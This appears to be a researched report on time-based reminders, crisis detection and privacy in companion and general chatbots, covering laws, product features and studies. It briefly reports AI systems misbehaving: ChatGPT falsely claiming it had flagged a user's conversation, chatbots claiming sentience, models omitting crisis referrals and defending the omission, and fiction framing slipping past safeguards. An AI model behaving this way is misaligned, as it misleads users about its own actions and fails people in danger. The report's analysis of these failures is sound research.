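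A timer also needs a rule for when to reset. California requires reminders during "continuing" interactions, but FPF points out that the law doesn't define an interruption, so a bathroom break might reset the clock. If Ben were 16 and made his eight visits in one evening, one service could count them as a single session and remind him to take a break, while another could count eight short sessions and never remind him.

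These laws leave out many people who use chatbots for work, which should reduce the number of pointless reminders. China's Measures exclude work assistants, customer service, education and research tools unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. The American laws have similar exceptions. But California and Washington define a companion by what a chatbot can do, so a general-purpose chatbot could count as one even if few people use it for company. Every three hours, a service in Washington might then have to tell someone fixing a hobby project that it isn't human. Someone doing the same thing at work might not get the notice, because the law defines a user as a person who uses the chatbot for personal purposes.

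### Does China's two-hour reminder apply to everyone?

Article 18 of China's Measures requires providers to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Separately, if a provider finds that a user is becoming overly dependent or addicted, it must show a pop-up or similar notice saying that the content comes from an AI.

The text of China's rules doesn't support limiting the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, the reminder has its own sentence, which doesn't mention dependence. The Chinese wording in the Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), a newspaper investigation of how companies were applying the rules, has the same structure. However, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), another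 law firm's summary, lists both duties as applying only when a user shows signs of dependence.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment also supports this reading, because it made the two-hour rule a separate article with no condition about dependence. The reminder therefore applies to every user of a covered service, including people who are well.

The draft rule required services to tell users to pause after more than two hours of use. The final rule only requires services to remind users to pay attention to how long they have been chatting, but it clearly requires this reminder every two hours.

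The rules for minors are stricter. Services may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with regular "reality reminders" and options for limiting time. The Measures don't set a specific time limit.

### Where do the two- and three-hour intervals come from?

No legislature appears to have published evidence for the number of hours it chose. China's Measures give no reason for choosing two hours, and neither did the notice that accompanied the draft. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026), an article for the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the engineer Zheng Qinghua presents the two-hour reminder as a protection against mistaking an AI for a person. But a message about time doesn't correct that mistake, and the explanation would fit one hour or four hours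 equally well.

The three-hour interval in American laws seems to have spread by imitation. New York chose it, and California and Oregon followed. FPF describes California's law as building on earlier efforts, including New York's, and says that Oregon and Washington kept many of the California law's core elements. California and Oregon both require companies to use evidence-based methods to detect or measure suicidal thoughts, but neither applies that standard to its own three-hour interval.

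The number couldn't have come from research on older media or on chatbots. Estimates of when screen use becomes a problem range from one to five hours a day in research on older media, and nobody in the chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues came close to averaging two hours a day.

### Reminders in ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. In the pop-up shown in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users can choose "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful." OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the pop-up appears, and it planned to keep adjusting the timing so that reminders would feel natural.

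The announcement also says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as evidence that the product is useful. By that standard, Ben's 56 visits a week would count as strong evidence that ChatGPT is useful to him.

Anthropic's break reminders for Claude use a different measure, the total time a person spends with it in a day. They are part of Reflect, a dashboard that lets people look back at how they use the chatbot, which Anthropic was testing in July 2026. 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you're using it too much* reported the launch, and Bonifacic (2026), in *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, recommended the reminders. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose the daily total that triggers a reminder, and the setting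 applies across the web, desktop and mobile versions. Users can also choose quiet hours, during which Claude adds a little friction, but they can always continue.

A 30-minute setting would affect Ben on a typical day as well as Ana on a Saturday, because it adds up all of a day's sessions. Quiet hours could also address lost sleep more directly than a session limit, since an hour of use at two in the morning probably reduces sleep more than three hours in the afternoon. But both features are optional, and although someone who wants to cut down may turn them on, someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to them has little reason to.

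Reminders that are on by default can reach people who wouldn't turn them on themselves. YouTube's *Take a break reminder* is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults. It pauses the video until the viewer dismisses the reminder or presses play. This probably interrupts viewers more than a similar notice would interrupt chatbot users, because a video would otherwise keep playing, while a chatbot already waits after every reply.

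In December 2024, Character.AI announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the platform. In October 2025, it went further and announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat time, starting at two hours a day. Because the ban ended these chats for minors altogether, any change in their well-being would be weak evidence about the effect of a reminder.

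### The first days of China's rules

The most visible effect of China's Measures was that companies withdrew some products. *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (Song and Wen, 2026) reports that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen closed their user-built characters on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the closures to the cost of complying and to uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction.

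Many users looked for replacements. The Beijing Daily found them discussing which companion apps to move to, how to recreate a character's personality in the new app and how to get around restrictions. Closing a service may therefore fail to reduce total use.

The newspaper's reporters also tried several companion apps and found that measures against addiction were often a formality. In one app, Xingye, a notice about a file containing "new secrets" appeared after a reporter had exchanged just over ten rounds of messages with a new character. Unlocking the file cost 400 diamonds, the app's currency, or about four yuan. A user could therefore see an invitation to keep going within minutes, but a reminder about the time appeared only after two hours.

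Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told Zhong that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't by themselves show that a company has done its duty. Yao said regulators should also ask whether the design encourages people to keep talking and whether the company acts when it finds a risk. Xue told Song and Wen that nobody yet knows how well the time limits, warnings and crisis alerts will work.

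### Pop-ups on slot machines

Online gambling offers a better test of reminders, because researchers can see whether people stop. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is “Pop-up” Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, studied a website that began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive games. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Nine times as many gamblers stopped at 1,000 games after the change, but they were only about 1% of those who saw the message.

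The wording of a pop-up message made some difference, but few players stopped after seeing either version. In *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (2015), Auer and Griffiths compared a plain message with one that also told players that few people play so many games and that playing longer doesn't improve the chance of winning. Across 1.6 million sessions, 0.67% of players who saw the plain message stopped, compared with 1.39% of those who saw the longer one.

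A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth et al., 2021), is more encouraging. It found an average effect on behaviour of about half a standard deviation. But many of the experiments took place in laboratories, where people know someone is watching. They also measured other outcomes, such as the size of bets, which may be easier to change than the decision to stop. The results from the gambling website seem a better guide to the effect of a chatbot reminder that someone sees alone at midnight.

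Suppose 10,000 chatbot users reach a time limit and 10% of them are struggling, which is close to the share among the heaviest users if the correlation matches the average for screen time. If the reminder worked as well as the better gambling message, and equally well for everyone, about 139 people would stop, including about 14 of the 1,000 who were struggling.

The comparison with gambling may make chatbot reminders look more useful than they are. A gambler loses money on average with every extra game, so nearly everyone who stops benefits. An extra hour with a chatbot might keep someone from sleeping, or it might help them finish a job application. However, the gambling figures may understate the effect of reminders because they count only people who stopped immediately. A reminder could also lead someone to stop ten minutes later or start the next session with a plan.

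Better timing might help more than better wording. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that used machine learning to decide when to interrupt people who were overusing their phones, explained its decisions and learned from their feedback. In an eight-week field experiment with 71 people, the system reduced how often they opened the apps by 7.0% to 8.9%. This reduction was modest, and the system needed much more information than a timer does.

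### China's limits on video games

A mandatory limit may not work better than a message that people can dismiss. In November 2019, China restricted video game players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this limit in *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*, using records of more than seven billion hours of play.

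Heavy play didn't fall after the rule, and accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show it in any given week as before. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or more as practically meaningful, so they don't interpret this as a real increase.

The study can't show that the limits had no effect on children, because the records didn't separate minors from adults. If adults account for most heavy play, a large drop in play among 14-year-olds might barely change the total. But children could also have evaded the limits by using an adult's account. The Beijing Daily warns that minors may get around identity checks on companion apps in the same way.

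Zendle and colleagues measured playing time, not well-being. Even if a limit reduced chatting among minors, researchers would still have to find out whether the minors slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another app.

### Can notices do harm?

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeated notices that a chatbot is an AI could hurt some of the people the laws are meant to protect. People who seek out a companion chatbot usually know that it is software. For a lonely person with nobody else to confide in, a reminder that their only listener isn't human may deepen the loneliness without correcting any mistake. The argument is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested it on companion users.

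The opposite claim also lacks evidence. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, say that emotional dependence becomes much less likely when people clearly know they are talking to a machine, but they cite nothing to support this. Kirk and colleagues asked participants in their trial to talk with an AI model, and the warmer versions still made people more attached.

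Some users like chatbots partly because they aren't people. A middle-school student told Zhong that talking to an AI felt safe because he didn't have to fear being blamed, and that its patient replies made him feel understood. Yao suggests that children may gradually care less about whether they are talking to a machine and more about getting a response. Such children would learn nothing new from a notice that they are talking to an AI.

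AI notices may be more useful to someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious or human, but only if the chatbot doesn't contradict the notices. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Someone shown a notice every three hours would also see hundreds of such messages. Washington's law partly addresses this by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice.

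Break reminders carry a different risk, because they appear regardless of what the user is talking about. A man might spend an hour and 55 minutes working up to telling a chatbot that he wants to die, then see a cheerful pop-up at the two-hour mark suggesting that he take a break. He can dismiss it, but he may also take it as a sign that he has talked for too long.

Forced endings are probably more dangerous. Morrin points out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends early or against their wishes. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and an unexpected disconnection can interrupt that improvement and prevent the service from arranging further help. Morrin compares a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue to a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult.

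This evidence is indirect, as Morrin acknowledges. Patients who leave therapy early may already be doing worse, and a chatbot isn't a trained counsellor, so losing it may do less harm. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely. But they had agreed to stop and knew when the break would end, unlike someone who reaches a hard limit in the middle of a crisis. The evidence is a good reason to be careful about automatic cut-offs, but a much weaker reason to object to a notice with a button to continue.

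Frequent notices could also lead people to ignore them all. Someone who sees a break reminder every hour for months may automatically dismiss a crisis message too. Morrin warns more generally that excessive interruptions can seem intrusive and drive users away, possibly to a service with weaker safeguards.

### The case for a timer

The best argument for timed reminders is that they can be worthwhile even if they rarely help. A service already records when messages arrive, so a reminder takes little work to add, and most people who don't need it lose only a second or two. Across millions of users, helping even one person in a thousand notice that it is three in the morning could justify that interruption.

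Timers are also predictable. Everyone who reaches the limit gets the same message, so it doesn't imply that the company considers the user ill. Regulators can check compliance by using an app for two hours and seeing whether the reminder appears, whereas checking a classifier for emotional dependence requires labelled conversations and agreement about what dependence is. A timer also works the same way in every language, doesn't require reading private messages, and can reach people whose words show no sign of trouble.

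Reminders are most useful for people who have lost track of time or whose use is extreme. If Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT were continuous enough to trigger a reminder every two hours, he would have seen about 150. If each one independently had the 1.39% success rate of the better gambling message, the chance that at least one would have made him stop is about 88%. The real chance was probably much lower, because someone who has dismissed 20 reminders is likely to dismiss the next one. Stopping for an evening also wouldn't necessarily have ended the delusion.

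If a long conversation has made the model less safe, a notice could offer to start a new one as well as suggest a pause. Microsoft's cap on Bing sessions forced users to start a new one, but a notice could leave the choice to them.

Companies could test all of this cheaply. OpenAI has said that it adjusts when its reminders appear, so it could randomly assign adults to receive them after one hour, after three hours or not at all. Counting how many people press "Keep chatting" would show whether the reminders interrupt use. To learn whether they help, the company would also have to ask participants over the following weeks how they slept, whether they saw other people and how they felt. Morrin proposes similar supervised experiments to compare ways of ending a conversation.

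## When should a chatbot intervene, and on which signals?

A service can show a break reminder to many people who don't need it and do little harm, but telling a man's sister that he may be suicidal is far more serious. Before taking a step like that, the service needs to know how often its warning sign is wrong, which depends heavily on how rare the problem is.

### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the percentages haven't changed, that means about 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the other two, with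 some people in more than one group.

These figures are based on what people wrote, not on diagnoses. They may include someone asking on behalf of a suicidal brother, and they leave out anyone who is planning suicide but doesn't mention it. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the result. It also says finding a useful share of them means accepting some false positives.

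### False alarms among a million users

Suppose a service has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide. This treats OpenAI's 0.15% figure as if it were the exact share of users at risk.

One possible rule flags users whose sessions exceed a limit, set so that it flags 5% of users who are not at risk. Session lengths are assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread among at-risk users and everyone else, but with an average that is 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations longer for at-risk users. The alternative is a classifier that reads messages, which is assumed to flag 80% of at-risk users over the week (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%).

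| Rule | At-risk users flagged, of 1,500 | Other users flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, at-risk sessions longer by 0.5 SD | 189 (13%) | 49,925 | 0.4% |
| Time, longer by 1 SD | 389 (26%) | 49,925 | 0.8% |
| Time, longer by 2 SD | 958 (64%) | 49,925 | 1.9% |
| Message classifier | 1,200 (80%) | 9,985 | 11% |
| Time (1 SD), then classifier | 311 (21%) | 499 | 38% |

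Even in the most favourable case, about 98% of the people flagged by the time rule are not at risk. With a difference of one standard deviation, the rule flags about 128 people who are not at risk for each person who is, compared with about eight for the classifier.

Nobody seems to have published how much longer at-risk users' sessions are. The average correlation of 0.176 between screen time and poor mental health is equivalent to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. If chatbots are similar, even the 0.5 row slightly overstates how well the time rule works. People in an acute crisis could have sessions that differ more from other users' than those of people with ordinary low mood, or their sessions could be shorter than average.

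The classifier's figures are also assumptions, and 99% specificity is harder to achieve than it sounds. If a user who isn't at risk sends 50 messages a week and the classifier's errors are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000 to reach that specificity. Psychosis and mania are rarer, at 0.07% by OpenAI's figure, so an equally accurate classifier would be correct for only 5% of the users it flagged.

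Requiring a long session before using the classifier raises the share of flagged users who are at risk to 38%, but it misses almost four-fifths of the people at risk. The classifier would never run on someone who sends four messages about wanting to die and then closes the app. The 38% is also based on the assumption that the session-length rule and the classifier make independent errors. Long sessions contain more messages that the classifier can get wrong, so the true figure would probably be lower.

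A better way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score needed for a flag, which is possible with most classifiers because they can give a score instead of a yes or no. If the scores also follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, a stricter cutoff could reach the same 38% while still catching about 57% of the people at risk. Real scores are messier, especially when people write fiction, but the gate has a large disadvantage because it excludes three-quarters of the people at risk before the classifier checks what they wrote.

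### How much evidence does each action need?

Let *p* be the share of flagged users who are at risk, *B* the good an action does for someone at risk, and *C* the harm it does to someone who isn't. On average, the action does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently, if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

For example, suppose that asking "Are you safe right now?" does 100 times as much good for someone at risk as it does harm to someone it merely annoys. The question is worth asking if at least 1% of flagged users are at risk. The classifier easily meets that standard, but the time rule falls just short when at-risk sessions are one standard deviation longer. Now suppose that contacting a relative does half as much harm when the user is not at risk as it does good when the user is. At least a third of flagged users must then be at risk, and the classifier isn't accurate enough by itself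 to meet that standard. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate how evidence that is good enough to justify asking a question can be far too weak to justify contacting a relative.

Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument without the formula. They want more intrusive actions to require more evidence, and say that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a high-stakes action. The table applies this principle to six actions.

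| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about time | A brief interruption | A timer |
| Change in the chatbot's tone | A stiffer or more cautious reply | A weak sign in the text |
| Check-in question | Some awkwardness or annoyance | An ambiguous remark, or a weak sign that recurs |
| Crisis resources | The user may feel brushed off | Any plausible sign of suicidal thoughts |
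| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | A strong sign of serious danger |
| Contacting someone | The user loses control of a secret | Danger confirmed by a person, and usually the user's earlier consent |

The actions that do the least harm to users who are not at risk hardly need a warning sign. If a notice did 1,000 times as much good for a person at risk as harm to anyone else, it would be worth showing to every user, because 0.15% of users are at risk and the formula requires only 0.1%. But a notice probably does little for someone who is suicidal, so the real ratio may be much lower.

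A check-in question is especially useful because the answer is new evidence. Suppose the service asks everyone the classifier flags whether they are thinking about suicide, and 70% of those at risk say yes, compared with 2% of the others. About 81% of the people who say yes would be at risk, and the question would identify 56% of all at-risk users. Both figures are far better than the time gate's, and no stranger has to read the conversation. Some suicidal people will deny it, so the service should still offer a crisis line to anyone whose messages were alarming.

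Nguyen and colleagues suggest responses tailored to each sign of dependence. If someone keeps asking a chatbot to judge their feelings, it could ask what they think before it answers, or offer several possibilities instead of one verdict. If someone writes that nobody else understands them, it could encourage them to consider other sources of support. These responses can help even if the user isn't unwell, so they are reasonable when the evidence is weak. Researchers have not yet tested whether these responses reduce dependence.

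Weak evidence can't justify ending a conversation, closing an account, telling somebody else, or keeping a permanent record that a person is unstable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm can do harm if it leads a service to discourage a relationship the user finds supportive. Such harm may matter most to people who have few other places to turn for help.

### Rerouting, crisis lines and Trusted Contact

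OpenAI already uses several of these actions. By October 2025, it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. A mistaken switch does the user little harm, although someone who likes a particular model may resent losing it mid-conversation. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain or an international directory elsewhere. When a user threatens other people, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account.

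In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.

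A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without quotations or transcripts, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in with the user.

This design deals with several of the drawbacks in the table. The user consents before the crisis, chooses who will hear about it, and gets a warning. A person also checks the software's assessment. An hour could still be too long for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT also has to respond during the conversation.

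Human review is hard to scale. If Trusted Contact covered all of ChatGPT's billion weekly users and relied on the hypothetical classifier above, reviewers would receive about 11 million cases a week. At five minutes each, that would require about 23,000 full-time reviewers. The real number must be far smaller, because Trusted Contact covers only people who have signed up and OpenAI can set a stricter cutoff. But staffing already seems to limit other reviews. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is meant to check.

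Trusted Contact also can't help people who haven't set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new ChatGPT account and was never told about the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

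Experts who spoke to NPR saw some promise in the idea. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, said that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may therefore be reluctant to nominate anyone, particularly if they have never told anyone how they feel. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

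OpenAI has had a similar system for teenagers since September 2025, when it introduced parental controls that let parents with linked accounts receive safety notifications. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts failed. A missed alert can be worse than no system if parents take silence to mean that their child is safe.

### Do chatbots act on the distress they recognise?

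A service can detect a crisis and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The study found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help, according to TIME's report, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026).

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and agreed on criteria for a good reply in each conversation, such as recognising the danger, calming the person or naming a suitable service. Three AI judges checked the models' final replies against these criteria. The median model met 71.4% of them, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

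Rein and colleagues' main finding is what they call the recognition-action gap. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the person to help. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations in this gap and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route, which is equivalent to about 2% of all the conversations with full recognition. Most failures were incomplete or generic advice. However, the final reply offered no route to help in 18% of the 200, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and then dropped it.

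Models also recognised crises less reliably than the headline suggests. The study's counts imply that they failed at least one recognition criterion in about 32% of conversations, and met them all but missed a step towards help in another 24%. Improving only detection or only referrals would therefore leave many replies incomplete.

The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. Scores were also about the same when users were planning or attempting suicide as when they were contemplating it, though a good response should become more active as the danger increases.

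After a model missed a criterion, Rein and colleagues showed it a reply that met that criterion. Most of the lost marks came from cases where the model could identify the better reply when given the criterion, but otherwise preferred its own. Models often defended the omission, and the study can't show whether the models or the clinicians were right. The length or style of the replies may also explain some of the preference.

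An intervention can fail when it relies on a badly chosen signal. One model's safety filter blocked the reply entirely in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so someone calmly describing a plan usually got an answer. A test that counted only harmful replies would have treated every blocked reply as a success.

Other tests partly support these findings. GeekWire reports that the company Mpathic also found that models generally avoided harm and often recognised distress, but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported better results in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released since May 2024. The newer models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, and connected people to human support significantly more often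 than older ones.

The studies are compatible, since a model can improve a lot and still omit something a clinician would include. Rein and colleagues also tested models outside their usual apps. Transluce found that consumer apps weren't generally safer, apart from their crisis resource banners. A banner could supply a phone number that the model's reply leaves out, so some users get more help than *DistressBench* would count. But a banner wouldn't calm the person or help them make a plan for the night.

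### The case against reading messages

A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so running a classifier doesn't in itself expose the message to another person. How much privacy the user loses depends on who sees the result and how long the service keeps it. Using a label to adjust the next reply and then deleting it is much less intrusive than keeping a profile that lists someone as suicidal for years.

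Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if a company reuses the labels to personalise its product or keep people engaged. A service that knows which users can't bear to be alone could direct them to other people, or it could keep them chatting by sending a message from their favourite character at bedtime. Conversations also contain secrets about partners and relatives who never agreed to monitoring. The researchers recommend collecting as little data as possible, explaining how the service uses it and giving users control over it.

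People already read some chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Users who learn of this may reasonably doubt that a company will read their messages only in an emergency.

That doubt could stop people from asking for help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. If she had expected a stranger to read her messages, she might not have written them. But those messages were also the clearest warning, and a service that didn't look for such warnings couldn't have acted on them.

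No study seems to have measured how often monitoring discourages people from confiding in a chatbot. A trial could tell a randomly chosen group of users that a person may review messages about serious danger, then compare what they disclose with what other users disclose. For now, the possibility that it does discourage them is a good reason to ask for consent in advance, as Trusted Contact does, but a weaker reason to forbid a chatbot from responding to what a user has just told it.

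Another objection is that users can't easily discover or correct the system's mistakes. For example, ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had flagged his conversation. According to Futurism, ChatGPT can't detect whether the software behind it has raised a flag. A novelist who asks why the chatbot's replies have suddenly become cautious may therefore get a confident but invented explanation. Services should tell users about any flag that has real consequences and let them challenge it.

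Even then, clinicians will sometimes disagree about whether the chatbot made a mistake. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable.

A timer avoids most of these problems, but it can't replace reading messages in a crisis, because it misses more than a third of the people at risk even in the most favourable row of the table.

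### Gaming a threshold

Once a threshold is public, people and companies can change their behaviour to avoid it. A user who dislikes a two-hour reminder can close the conversation after 115 minutes and open another. A company could end every session just before the limit and send a notification inviting the user back. Its recorded sessions would be shorter even though people spent just as long chatting.

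Text is harder to game, but not impossible. Someone who knows a certain phrase leads to human review may avoid it or say it's part of a short story. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested it might be about the user. Presenting a request as fiction can therefore get past some safeguards even if the rule is never published.

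Companies can also game a test of how well their chatbots respond. In *DistressBench*, longer replies tended to score higher because they have room to satisfy more items on a checklist. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. A company could raise its score by adding every hotline and safety step to every answer, but someone in crisis might not read the whole reply.

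Regulators could ask companies to publish their error rates instead of the exact triggers, and to let outsiders test the system with cases the company hasn't seen. Rein and colleagues use a version of this approach, releasing half of their conversations and keeping the rest private. Users can't easily challenge a rule they aren't allowed to see, but services could make this easier by explaining which kinds of behaviour they look for and what happens after a flag, without revealing the cutoff.

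### Can time add context to other signals?

Total minutes are a crude measure, but usage records could help a service interpret what someone writes. Ana normally chats for three hours on a Saturday. If she began doing so every night, her use would have changed even though no single session was longer than usual. Ben's 56 short visits a week might mean more if he had made only five a week until last month.

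The evidence for comparing people with their own norm is indirect. Boer and colleagues found that rising problems with social media predicted later attention difficulties, while rising use did not. This suggests that a sudden increase in use may be a weak warning sign unless it comes with signs of lost control. But their yearly surveys couldn't detect a change over a few days like the one in Brooks's case.

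A personal norm also produces false alarms. Suppose a service checks each person's use every day and flags any day so unusual that it would happen by chance only 1% of the time. An ordinary user would then get nearly four flags a year, even without the changes caused by holidays, illnesses and work deadlines. New users have no norm yet. If someone's use rises slowly over a year, their norm will rise with it and the service may never flag them.

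Chatbot use through the night is more directly connected to harm because it can replace sleep. A reduced need for sleep is also a symptom of mania. But nurses, new parents and people with jet lag also chat at four in the morning, and researchers don't seem to have tested whether night-time chatbot use predicts harm. Nguyen and colleagues leave session timing to future studies, which could check whether it adds information beyond the text of the conversations.

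If it does, a service should combine session length with the classifier's score instead of using it as a gate. In the example of a million users, suppose that at-risk users' sessions are longer by one standard deviation and that session length and the classifier's score are independent within each group. Weighting the two optimally would raise the share of at-risk users caught from 80% to about 84%, or about 60 more people, without adding false alarms. The time gate, by comparison, lost almost 900.

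Timing could also help a chatbot choose what to ask. If someone writes at four in the morning that they have finally understood how everything is connected, the chatbot could ask when they last slept. Someone working a night shift can easily answer that, and if the person says they haven't slept for three days and don't feel tired, that is a much better reason for concern than the length of the session.
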